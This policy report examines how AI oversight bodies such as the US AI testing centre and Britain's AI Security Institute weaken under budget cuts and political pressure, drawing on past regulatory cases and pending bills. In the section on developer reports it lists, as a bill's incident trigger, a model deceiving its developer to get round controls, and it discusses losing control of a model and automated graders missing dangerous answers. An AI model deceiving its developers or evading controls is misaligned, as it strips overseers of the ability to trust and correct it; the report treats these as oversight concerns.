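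His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and the government did not explain his departure (Collins, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). A Commerce spokesperson said that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would become acting head (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). In November, Raman was still running both the centre, which tests the most advanced AI models, and NIST, which has more than 2,700 posts.

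The centre continued testing throughout. Transformer described its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They included Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend. But the staff had little influence. They appear to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted it, yet a handful of senior officials and presidential advisers made that decision largely without them.

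### Tests without published results

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of them. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. If they were right, the government was paying twice for the same work, which required some of its scarcest expertise.

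There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. But many of the centre's reports were useful to people choosing AI products. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, pointed out in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) that its findings on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He supported the security agencies' role and asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible.

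The centre was still publishing in July, when it and AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited the assessment in an August letter to the commerce secretary. He complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI plan required it to study both. In November, the Associated Press article carried by ABC News described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

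Officials' instruction to the centre to publish no reports saved almost nothing, because the centre still had to run the tests. It also undermined the case for the larger budget, because two months earlier, in April, NIST had justified the increase by the number of reports the centre would publish.

Outsiders could not easily judge the testing system by other means. In May the Commerce Department took down web pages about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

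### Moving closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to The Information, as summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

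Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, argued that nonpartisan technical experts should do this work. The fear has some basis, since the White House had already removed a director over his former employer and helped to stop the centre's reports.

Others think the centre will gain prominence, and perhaps funding, by being nearer to the president. In its earlier position, its tests counted for little when the government was deciding what to do about Anthropic's models. AISI also shows that closeness to power can help. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer judged that AISI had more influence across government than its American counterpart.

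But AISI still publishes, so readers can compare its findings with what ministers do. If the American centre reports only to the White House, outsiders cannot tell whether officials ignored or changed a warning. The administration asked for the $27 million in April, before the October plan, and the promised additional funding had not followed by early December. The move could still give the centre more influence over decisions, but for now there is stronger evidence that it threatens the centre's independence.

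### Scarcity, procedure and political choice

The shortage of money probably limited how much the centre could test. Transformer noted that documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about their recent models listed several weaknesses that AISI had found and none that the centre had found. AISI has more than three times the centre's staff. Even so, this was not the kind of shortage that a fiscal crisis produces, since in 2026 Congress put $405 million for one-off projects into the account that funds the centre, about 40 times what it gave the centre itself.

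The budget process harmed the centre in other ways, through the shutdown, the late appropriation for 2026 and the delay to the 34 new posts. A law providing stable funding for several years, even at the same low level, would have avoided most of this. A House bill would write the centre's duties into law and authorise $20 million for it, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

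Political decisions caused the most serious losses. Officials removed Burns and stopped the reports, and a budget of $27 million, or even $270 million, would not have prevented either decision. Fall's resignation is harder to classify because his reasons are unknown. It is also unclear why NIST left AI money unused in 2025, but it had the cash, so a shortage of funds was not the reason.

The American economy was growing throughout this period, so the centre's troubles cannot show how much a fall in tax revenue would reduce its testing. They do show that the centre would be vulnerable to cuts if a downturn came now, because it has no permanent director to object to them and few recent reports as evidence of what the country would lose.

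## Which oversight functions give way first

An oversight body under pressure rarely loses all its functions at once. CAISSI kept testing AI models in the summer of 2026 after officials told it to stop publishing the results. In 2025 the American tax service opened more audits of very large corporations while cutting back most other audits. Which function gives way first depends partly on whether a body is short of money or out of political favour. A shortage of money mostly weakens checks that need scarce specialists, which in AI means evaluation and audit. A hostile government can stop publication and enforcement even when the body is well funded.

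### The cases side by side

| Function | Nearest case | What was lost | How fast | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Forensic Science Service, England and Wales | The public laboratory, with about 60% of the market | 15 months from announcement to closure in 2012 | No public replacement by late 2026 |
| Audit | US tax audits | About half the audits of the largest corporations | 8 years, 2010–2018 | Staff grew by a third in 2024, then fell below the old level by January 2026 |
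| Standards work | OSHA, the US workplace safety agency | Progress on new safety standards | Within the first year of the 2013 cuts | Unknown |
| Incident reporting | Ontario's water laboratories | Many warnings of unsafe water | Within a year of the 1996 handover | 4 years, after the Walkerton deaths |
| Publication | CAISSI | Most reports on AI models | Months, after an instruction in June 2026 | None by November 2026 |
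| Enforcement | HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator | 42% of the offences it prosecuted each year | 10 years from 2009–10 | None by 2026 |

The fast losses followed a single decision, such as closing a laboratory or telling staff not to publish, while the slow ones came largely from people leaving. Of the six functions, only incident reporting in Ontario clearly recovered, and only because of a disaster.

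Thrift supervision in Dallas recovered sooner, in a little over two years, partly because other districts could lend it staff. An AI testing body would have few places to borrow staff from, since only a handful of governments employ people who do the same work.

CAISSI still contributed to some public work. In October the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry, produced in partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A benchmark helps others test models, but it does not replace the government's own findings about them.

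### Why managers freeze hiring

Research on cutback management, which is how public managers handle shrinking budgets, began with a 1978 article by Charles Levine. *Literature Review on Cutback Management* (Raudla, Savi and Randma-Liiv, 2013) covers the studies that followed. Most were about American local governments and British ministries, so they are only an indirect guide to regulators.

Managers often refuse at first to believe that a cut is real or permanent, which Levine called the "Tooth Fairy Syndrome". Once they have to act, a hiring freeze is attractive because they don't have to lay anyone off or decide which work matters least. Levine described it as "a convenient short-run strategy to buy time and preserve options".

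Cutting staff through attrition leaves the loss of skills to chance. Cayer, in *Human Resource Management Lessons from Past Fiscal Crises*, points out that managers cannot predict which posts will fall vacant, and that some units lose people much faster than others. When Cincinnati tried replacing one employee for every three who left, its workforce shrank erratically. At an AI testing body, the departure of one virologist could end a whole line of tests.

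Spreading a cut evenly is similarly appealing because it requires little analysis, avoids a fight over who should suffer and looks fair. Levine thought it suitable for shallow, temporary cuts of up to about 7 per cent of a budget in one year or 15 per cent over three. The automatic US cuts of 2013, at about 5 per cent, were within that limit, but Ontario's environment ministry lost 41 per cent of its operating spending in one year. Once a cut has used up an organisation's slack, output falls by a larger percentage than the budget.

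Levine also warned that an across-the-board cut might go unnoticed in a large general department but stop a small specialised unit from functioning. Most AI oversight bodies are small and specialised, so 7 per cent is probably too high a limit for them.

Later studies confirmed only part of this account. Hiring freezes and delays to investment and maintenance were among the first and most common responses, but across-the-board cuts were less common than the theory predicted. Most studies of American local governments found little sign of them, while states usually combined across-the-board and targeted cuts. Many studies found that governments became more selective as a crisis deepened, but several found no such sequence and concluded that managers cut whatever they could control.

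At an AI testing body, that would mean the money for new tests and for sending experts to standards meetings.

### Five tests of fragility

The cases and this research suggest five questions about any oversight work: does the law require it, does anyone notice when it stops, does it need scarce staff, can the body restart it later, and is each check becoming more expensive?

A legal duty protects oversight best when it includes a number or a date, as the CFTC's duty to examine major clearing houses every year did. The EU AI Act's requirement of adequate resources is much vaguer. CAISI has even less protection because, as America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* notes, no statute authorises it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced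 by House Science* (2026).

Visibility mattered in Britain, where councils protected food hygiene staff much better than the staff who check labels. The wider evidence is less clear, and Raudla and her colleagues found mixed support for the idea that vocal client groups protect a programme. But in Finland in the early 1990s, politicians did cut alcoholism treatment and other services for marginal groups more than the rest.

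Agencies have trouble keeping scarce specialists and take a long time to replace them. In the 2010s the US Internal Revenue Service lost a larger share of its revenue agents than of its whole workforce, and state pollution agencies cut enforcement more after losing staff than after losing funding.

How easily work restarts depends on what is left after the interruption. A tax auditor can return to an old file if the legal deadline has not passed. Expertise is harder to recover, as the decline of forensic science in Britain shows.

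Rising costs can weaken oversight even if nobody cuts the budget, which is a particular danger for AISI's tests of hacking ability.

### A ranking for AI

The table applies these questions to AI oversight, ranking functions from the most likely to weaken when money is short to the most likely to survive. The order is an inference, because no AI body has been through a deep recession, and adjacent functions could easily swap places.

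| Function | Does the law require it? | Would people notice? | Scarce staff? | Easy to restart? | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluation | Rarely | Slowly | Yes, very | No | Rising fast |
| 2. Audit | Rarely | Slowly | Yes | Partly | Rising |
| 3. Standards work | Indirectly, in the EU | Industry would | Yes | Mostly | Fairly steady |
| 4. Enforcement | Usually a power, not a duty | Complainants would | Partly | Partly | High for large firms |
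| 5. Publication | Rarely | Fairly soon | Few needed | Yes | Low |
| 6. Incident reporting | Yes, in California and the EU | Slowly | Few needed | Yes | Low |

Evaluation gives way first in this ranking because it does badly on all five questions. Cuts would probably reduce the depth of tests before their number. A body could still put every new model through a cheap set of standard questions while giving up long cyberattack tests or laboratory studies of biological risk. The main argument against this ranking is that national security gives some evaluations powerful supporters, as AISI's extra £120 million suggests.

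Audits of AI developers would be nearly as fragile, but if a company has to keep its safety records, an auditor can still examine them two years late. The greater danger is that audit requirements never take effect, as with Colorado's impact assessments, or take effect late, as with the EU's rules for high-risk systems.

If a government paused its standards work, the committees would continue, because companies that need a standard would keep sending their engineers. The finished standard might suit those companies better if no public expert had taken part. The government could easily resume its work, but changing an agreed standard could take years. In 2013, OSHA chose to protect enforcement at the expense of standards, which suggests that other agencies might do the same.

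Enforcement is less vulnerable than evaluation because cases can wait, within legal time limits, and lawyers are easier to find than people who can test an advanced model. But a regulator without evaluators would struggle to prove that a model was unsafe, so enforcement would weaken some time after evaluation did. Ireland's data protection office saw a similar delay when its budget grew, taking years to turn the extra money into large fines.

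Publishing a finished report costs little, so a shortage of money is a poor reason to stop. Incident reporting costs the government even less when the law makes companies do it, and it would probably remain formally in place through almost any cut. The government's ability to assess the reports is more vulnerable. California's emergency services office could receive every report on time and have nobody able to judge whether a developer's account of a failure made sense.

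### Pay at AI companies

Public bodies have always lost specialists to industry, but the pay gap is especially wide in AI. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), an advertisement for a job testing advanced models, offered between $121,785 and $197,200 a year. Accel's *Research Engineer, Knowledge Foundations*, a listing for a job at Anthropic, gives a range of $350,000 to $850,000. The bottom of Anthropic's range was 77 per cent above the top of NIST's. By comparison, thrift examiners in 1984 would have needed a rise of only 31 per cent to match the FDIC's average.

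Shares widen the pay gap, because Anthropic offers them on top of salary, including for a technical post that starts at $500,000. The company spent $1.7 billion on its staff in one quarter of 2026, or $107,000 per worker each month, according to Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. Two months at that rate comes to more than the NIST post paid in a year. The comparison is uneven, because a company's staff bill normally includes shares and benefits as well as salaries.

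The pay gap affects beginners too. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that people who join AI companies straight from a doctorate often receive twice the pay cap for most government workers. NIST has used a special power to hire AI testers directly because of a "severe shortage of candidates".

Britain uses a technical allowance to narrow the pay gap. At the AI Security Institute's top salary of £145,000, the allowance accounts for £70,395, according to its 2026 job advertisement *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. Without it, the salary would be £74,605. Ministers looking for savings might find it easier to freeze this allowance than to reduce basic pay, but the staff it was meant to retain would be the most able to find work elsewhere.

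A crash in AI shares would make public jobs more attractive, but only bodies free to recruit could benefit. At the end of September 2026, none of CAISSI's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, although the administration had asked Congress for 34 new posts. Recruitment is also slow. One AISI job requires high-level security clearance, for which applicants typically need about ten years of residence in Britain. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) warns that hiring specialists for an AI emergency in the United States typically takes months, even though days matter.

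New bodies are also vulnerable to layoffs. In the American cuts of the early 1980s, employees on probation and those with the shortest service were among the first to go, and much of the staff of an AI testing body falls into those groups. New employees at CAISI may also have to serve a trial year, after which their jobs end unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest, so a manager could save money by not certifying them.

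### Why a missed year matters more in AI

Developers release new models every few months, and testing is most useful before release, when the company can still change the model. A later test can warn users, but by then people will already have used the model for months.

Models that anyone can download make the deadline stricter, because their developers cannot take them back. The AI Security Institute found that the leading downloadable models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A tester that missed a dangerous skill in a closed model would have perhaps half a year before the skill was available to everyone. A 43-day shutdown, like the American one in 2025, would use up between a fifth and a third of the four-to-seven-month gap.

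Unlike a tax auditor, a testing body does not have to work through a backlog, because it can skip obsolete models and resume with the newest. The gap in its measurements would still make it harder to judge how fast a dangerous ability was growing.

When government testers return after a funding gap, AI developers may no longer give them access to their models. Companies work with CAISSI voluntarily, whereas a water inspector returning after a freeze does not need the utility's permission to resume work. In September 2026 President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a pact that was also voluntary, ABC News reported. A developer that had released two models without government tests during the gap might see little reason to delay a third for testing.

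### Where the cases disagree

Ontario's environment ministry and Britain's protective regulators shrank after recessions, but American financial regulators grew after the crash of 2008. Timing explains part of the difference. The American increases came during the slump and just after it, and the CFTC's funding had stalled by 2012. Ontario made its deepest cuts in 1996, several years after its recession, and Britain made most of its cuts after 2010, when the economy was growing again. Over a decade, the three records look more alike, because in each place oversight lost money during a recovery. Ireland could not wait for a recovery and froze public hiring in March 2009, while its economy was still collapsing.

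Public blame explains some of the rest, since the public didn't blame the recession on food labels or unsafe warehouses. Elections also mattered. Funding began to fall after new majorities took office in Ontario in 1995, Britain in 2010 and the US House of Representatives in 2011. But Britain's outgoing government had planned cuts at a similar pace, so a change of party cannot fully explain the cuts.

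The evidence is also mixed on whether reduced oversight causes harm. British workplace deaths did not rise as inspections fell, and American air became cleaner while federal enforcement shrank, but randomised studies suggest that an inspection makes a workplace somewhat safer.

Simple arithmetic can reconcile these findings. Suppose inspectors visit 5 per cent of workplaces a year and never repeat a visit within five years. Suppose also that each visit reduces injuries at that workplace by 9 per cent for five years. At any time, a quarter of workplaces would be safer, and total injuries would be about 2 per cent lower than without inspections. Halving the number of visits would eventually raise injuries by only about 1 per cent. The effects of new machinery and the move from factory to office work would mask a change that small, although it could still mean thousands of injuries in a large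 country.

National averages are even less useful for rare disasters. Ontario's towns mostly had safe water in the four years after the province stopped testing, and thrifts reported healthy profits in 1985. Many of the dangers that AI bodies test for, such as help with building a biological weapon, also involve rare disasters. Several years without a disaster after a cut would therefore be weak evidence that the lost tests were unnecessary.

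### Shortage or political choice

Of these cases, Ireland's hiring freeze comes closest to a pure shortage of money, because it applied to most of the public sector and was not aimed at data protection. The American consumer finance bureau and CAISSI are at the other extreme. The bureau dropped most of its enforcement cases while it still had money. CAISSI's administration wanted to more than double its budget in April 2026, but at about the same time, according to Reuters, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. Two months later, officials told it to stop publishing. The thrift supervisors of the 1980s, Ontario, British austerity and the tax audits of the 2010s all combine shortage with political choice, and the evidence does not reliably separate the two.

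The studies of vacancies and workplace inspections in American states come closer to separating the effects of a weak economy from those of politics. Together they suggest that a weak economy mainly reduces the number of problems inspectors find, while politics mainly affects what then happens to the firms responsible. The evidence on politics is weaker.

If the pattern holds for AI, a recession would first lead testers to discover fewer dangerous abilities. A hostile government would be more likely to suppress a report or drop a case after the testers had done their work. Outsiders would find the recession's effect harder to detect, because there would be no suppressed report or dropped case to ask about.

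One cause can also follow the other, as happened in North Carolina. An AI body could enter a downturn with strong political support, lose a third of its specialists to a general hiring freeze, and then face a new government that saw no reason to replace them.

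## Ways to protect oversight, tested against the cases

None of the protections in these cases worked against every threat. Several kept oversight going when tax revenue was short, but a government that wanted less oversight could usually get round them.

| Protection | Case in its favour | Case against it | Use in a shortage of money | Use against a hostile government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year funding | The SEC, open during the 2013 shutdown on leftover money | The US tax service, which lost most of its 2022 enforcement grant | Good for short gaps | Weak |
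| Industry levy | US bank supervisors, who escaped the 2013 cuts | The Office of Thrift Supervision, lenient towards its largest payers | Good, with a reserve | Weak |
| Duty fixed in statute | The CFTC's yearly checks of major clearing houses | Colorado, which dropped most of its AI law's duties before they began | Good if the duty is specific | Moderate |
| Mandatory reporting | Ontario's water laboratories after August 2000 | British workplace accidents, of which HSE investigated about 4% | Good for information, poor for follow-up | Moderate if the reports are public |
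| Private auditors | Ontario's licensed laboratories | Ontario's unregulated laboratories before 2000 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Shared testing | Dallas in 1986, with 250 borrowed staff | AISI, which reportedly lost access to a new model in 2026 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Automation | US tax collection notices in 2025 | Computer monitoring of banks in the early 1980s | Good for routine checks | None |

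### Money for several years

Multi-year funding lets a body hire people and sign contracts without waiting for each annual vote. Over a long period, though, it lasts only if later legislatures leave the money in place. Congress took back 92 per cent of the enforcement money it had granted the tax service in 2022.

Legislatures can most easily cancel money that an agency has not yet committed, so a testing body could protect part of a grant by signing long computing contracts early. But any later cut would then fall more heavily on its staff and new tests.

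The Great American AI Act, a draft federal law from June 2026, proposed multi-year funding for the federal AI testing centre, then called CAISI. It would have authorised $100 million a year, about ten times the centre's 2026 budget, and moved the centre out of NIST, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The funding would have covered fiscal years 2027 to 2029. The centre could also have collected licence fees from private verifiers and paid technical experts more, but its authority would have ended three years after the law passed, according to a report carried by ArcaMax.

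Congress would still have had to appropriate the money, but the expiry date was a greater weakness. If a recession and a budget dispute had kept Congress busy in the third year, the centre's authority could have expired without a vote to abolish it.

### What a levy raises in a crash

Suppose an oversight body costs $80 million a year and charges developers 0.1 per cent of their revenue, which totals $80 billion. If a crash cuts that revenue by 40 per cent, to $48 billion, the same rate raises only $48 million. To keep its budget whole, the body needs a higher rate:

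$80 million ÷ $48 billion ≈ 0.167%

Otherwise it needs a reserve of $32 million for each bad year, or $96 million for three. An extra 0.02 per cent on the levy in good years would take six years to raise that much. Raising the rate during the crash is quicker, but companies that may be losing money would have to pay two-thirds more per dollar of revenue. A government trying to save their employees' jobs would probably listen to their objections.

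A better fee formula can shrink the funding gap. One option is to charge 0.1 per cent of revenue averaged over three years. Another is to raise half the budget through equal flat fees and the rest through a charge of 0.05 per cent of revenue.

| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | 0.1% of the year's revenue ($ million) | 0.1% of the three-year average ($ million) | Half flat fees, half 0.05% ($ million) |
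|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| First bad year | 48 | 48 | 69 | 64 |
| Second bad year | 48 | 48 | 59 | 64 |
| Third bad year | 48 | 48 | 48 | 64 |
| Total shortfall | | 96 | 64 | 48 |

The flat fees work only if all the developers survive, and there are few of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. If one of them earned 40 per cent of the revenue, it would pay $32 million under the simple levy. If that lab failed, or won a legal challenge that let it stop paying, the budget shortfall would be the same as in the crash.

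A large payer also has influence while it is financially healthy. Officials who wanted to block that company's main product would be putting two-fifths of their agency's income at risk, and the Office of Thrift Supervision's record suggests that this could make them cautious. The half-flat formula would reduce the company's share to 30 per cent, or $24 million, but a small developer with 5 per cent of the revenue would pay $10 million instead of $4 million.

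The formula for a levy matters less than the agency's right to spend the proceeds. If the agency needs an annual appropriation to spend them, the levy offers little protection from a budget cut, as the SEC and FDA found in 2013.

### Funding in the bills before Congress

Three bills to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The sponsors have said much more about the regulator's powers than about its budget.

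The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, proposed an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports, and license the private organisations that verify developers' safety work, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). But a post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, pointed out that the bill mentioned the office only in a definition. The bill also authorised no appropriation, gave the office no special hiring powers and allowed it to charge very few fees.

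The office would have had 180 days to issue its main rules. If Congress had passed the bill while agencies were running on a continuing resolution, the office might have had no money to start work. Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service.

The SAFE AI Act would probably need the most public staff, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Ten evaluators at each of five developers, at $250,000 each with benefits, would cost $12.5 million a year, more than CAISI's whole budget for 2026. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) includes civil penalties and emergency powers but does not mention how Congress would pay for the evaluators. Most of the bill's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed, and Colorado's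 experience shows that a law can change a lot in that time.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the third bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December. Like FRONTIER, it relies on private verifiers, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills' powers and timetables but don't discuss funding, which would determine how many of those powers the regulator could use in a recession.

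### Legal duties and missed deadlines

A legal duty to do a specific task gives managers a reason to protect it when they have to cut other work, as the CFTC's yearly examinations of major clearing houses show. A legal duty only to have an oversight body gives less protection. For example, an amendment from the House Science Committee (2026) would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish an AI centre within NIST. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but a future secretary could comply by keeping a very small one.

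The law must also specify what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. Developers could release a model anyway if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if the centre had the capacity to finish evaluations on time.

Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and the centre can test all of them in time. If a budget cut reduces its output by 30 per cent, it tests 14 and the other six reach the public untested, even though the testing duty is still in force and nobody has broken the law.

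If the law bars release until the government approves a model, the same budget cut delays those six models. Developers then have a reason to support the regulator's budget. American drug companies agreed to pay fees in 1992 partly because the FDA's reviews were so slow. But AI developers would also have a reason to press for quicker and shallower tests, so the law would need to set a minimum standard for the test as well as a deadline.

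Neither rule can make a hostile official use the law, as the American consumer finance bureau's dropped cases show.

### Reports from developers

Mandatory reporting moves most of the cost of gathering information to the company. It is also one of the easier protections to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among American states and other countries that developers should publish their plans for managing dangerous risks.

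Ontario's experience shows that a reporting rule needs a clear trigger and an official who can act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July version, lists four triggers:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

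The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This is much more precise than a duty to report "unsafe" models, but the bill does not define loss of control, so a developer worried about its share price might interpret that term narrowly.

Public reports can partly make up for missing inspectors, as they may have done for American air pollution. But the FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' assessment reports from freedom of information requests, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks bills. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report might reveal how to misuse a model. The July bill would still let state attorneys general opt in to receive certain reports, so a state could act if the federal office had too few people to read them.

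### Private auditors

A cut in public spending does not immediately stop audits that developers pay for. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, has already given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to be audited every year. A developer could pay its auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. The largest developers would also need assessments from a licensed verifier. In the July text, these were firms with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

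A crash could push a developer below those limits, and so out of the scheme, while people were still using its most dangerous model. The three-year period would delay this, but the Under Secretary could only raise the limits, not lower them to keep the developer in.

The auditors would be vulnerable too. A firm with two clients of similar size would lose about half its income if one collapsed, and in England a private forensic laboratory failed while public authorities depended on it. Competition also creates pressure to cut costs. In Walkerton, that pressure led the more careful laboratory to give up routine testing just before the outbreak.

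Private audits do not remove the need for public specialists either. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to judge each verifier's methods and revoke its licence if advances in technology made those methods obsolete. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent because there are so few frontier developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told senators in September that audits must be mandatory and independent. Ontario's record supports both conditions and a third, that auditors must send serious findings to the government whatever their contracts say.

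### An industry self-regulator

In October 2026 the White House task force considered a plan under which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, could let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Six frontier developers had signed the agreement that the task force was meant to carry out.

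The best-known American model is FINRA, a private non-profit organisation that regulates stockbrokers. It writes rules, examines firms and punishes those that break them. Its member firms fund it, so shutdowns and sequestration did not interrupt its work. Clayton once chaired the SEC, which oversees FINRA.

FINRA's investments lost about a quarter of their value in 2008, so an AI body that saved levy income for bad years should keep it in something safer than shares. Steady funding did not guarantee good supervision either. An internal review in 2009 found that FINRA had missed warnings about a fraud of about $7 billion run by the financier Allen Stanford.

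The comparison with AI is weak for two reasons. First, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can easily threaten its existence, whereas an AI organisation might begin with six members. Second, brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. No public regulator has comparable authority over AI developers. An industry body could write technical standards and pay for routine checks in a recession, but without such a regulator above it, its members could weaken the checks when money ran short.

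The economist Orynbayev (2026), in *We need a Department of AI*, doubts that self-regulation or a single White House official would be enough, and wants a fully staffed department. A new department would provide more people, but it would also be a large and visible target for cuts.

### Testing with other countries

Countries can protect oversight by dividing the work. If two institutes can each run ten thorough tests a year but mostly test the same models, agreeing on who tests what could give them up to 20 different tests. If one lost half its funding, they could still run 15 between them. CAISI and AISI have published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and Ireland's small data protection office drew on other countries' work to audit Facebook.

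Shared testing works best when only one partner is short of money. The districts that lent examiners to Dallas in 1986 still had enough staff of their own, but a worldwide AI crash could hit every testing body in the same year. Each government might also cut its own tests, expecting another to continue. Partners therefore need a written agreement on who tests what and how much notice each must give before stopping.

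A foreign institute with the money to test a model may still lack access to it, because an American order or the developer's refusal can block access. A partner that has tested the model may also be unable to share its results if they are classified.

### Automated testing and review

AI can now do part of the testing. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one AI model to hold test conversations with another, while a third grades the transcripts. Testers describe each situation in ordinary language, so they can explore many situations with little effort. A public body that relied only on Petri would depend on software from a company it was supposed to check.

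Government agencies also report that AI saves time in other work. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, quotes an official at the National Institutes of Health who said AI had helped researchers discover in days, instead of months, that an approach would fail. A State Department official estimated that its chatbot saved employees about two hours a week. That is 5 per cent of a 40-hour week, which is useful but not enough to replace a third of an agency's specialists.

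Review may offer larger savings. If a test produces 10,000 transcripts and a person can read 20 an hour, reading them all takes 500 hours. If an AI grader flags 300 as suspicious, a person can read those and a random 200 of the rest in 25 hours, a saving of 95 per cent.

If the reviewer finds nothing dangerous in the 200 randomly chosen transcripts, the true share of dangerous answers among the unflagged transcripts could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That is roughly 145 dangerous answers that the grader missed. Without the random sample, the body could not estimate how many the grader had missed.

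Budget pressure can remove human checks on AI. At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with the agents continuously monitored and given minimal access to systems. An official from the border agency at the same event favoured keeping people involved.

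Rojas was discussing a department's own use of AI, where limits on an agent's access can prevent some of the damage. Those limits help less in judging an AI company's model, because the main risk there is that the grader reaches the wrong conclusion. American bank regulators similarly counted on computers in the early 1980s, and were short of examiners when the number of problem banks rose.

Automated notices helped keep American tax revenue up in 2025, though finding hidden income still required people. An AI oversight body could reasonably automate its standard tests and the first reading of transcripts, and keep its specialists for investigating new dangers and checking the automated results.

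### The case for tighter budgets

Some critics of regulation argue that less money can make an agency better. Marcus Peacock, a former deputy head of the Environmental Protection Agency, made a careful version of this argument in *How Declining Budgets at U.S. Regulatory Agencies Could Improve Performance* (2016). He wrote that the effect of cuts depended on how managers handled them. He warned against "mindless austerity" that angers employees, and urged managers to work with them on "frugal innovations" that permanently improve a programme.

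Some of the evidence supports him. American workplace inspectors could have prevented more injuries by targeting their inspections better, and Ireland's audit of Facebook was a frugal innovation. An AI oversight body could similarly stop running standard tests that every good model now passes.

But agencies often fail to meet Peacock's condition. They commonly start with a hiring freeze, and a general cut can also remove the analysts needed for better targeting. Reform also takes time, which Ontario's ministers did not allow when they handed water testing to private laboratories.

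The evidence therefore supports asking a regulator to find savings while it has enough staff and time to plan them, rather than cutting its budget first and expecting the improvements to follow.

### Should hospitals come first?

In a fiscal crisis, a finance minister may have to choose between paying for an AI tester and paying for a nurse. The nurse's value is obvious, while the tester may find nothing for years. Benefit cuts also quickly harm people on low incomes, so there is a strong moral case for protecting them.

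England's health service costs roughly £200 billion a year, so AISI's planned £60 million would run it for less than three hours. This is a limited argument for keeping AISI, because every small agency can make it and small savings add up. An oversight body still needs to show that its work is worth more than other uses of the money.

Some regulators can show that their work is good value for money. American workplace inspections cost at most a few thousand dollars for each serious injury they prevented, which compares well with many kinds of medical care. No comparable figure exists for AI testing. Orynbayev argues that stronger oversight would preserve investors' trust and make a crash less likely, but this prediction is untested.

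A government in a severe crisis could reasonably cut an AI oversight body's budget along with other budgets. The better evidence supports protecting a small core of the body's work, where a loss would be dangerous or slow to repair.

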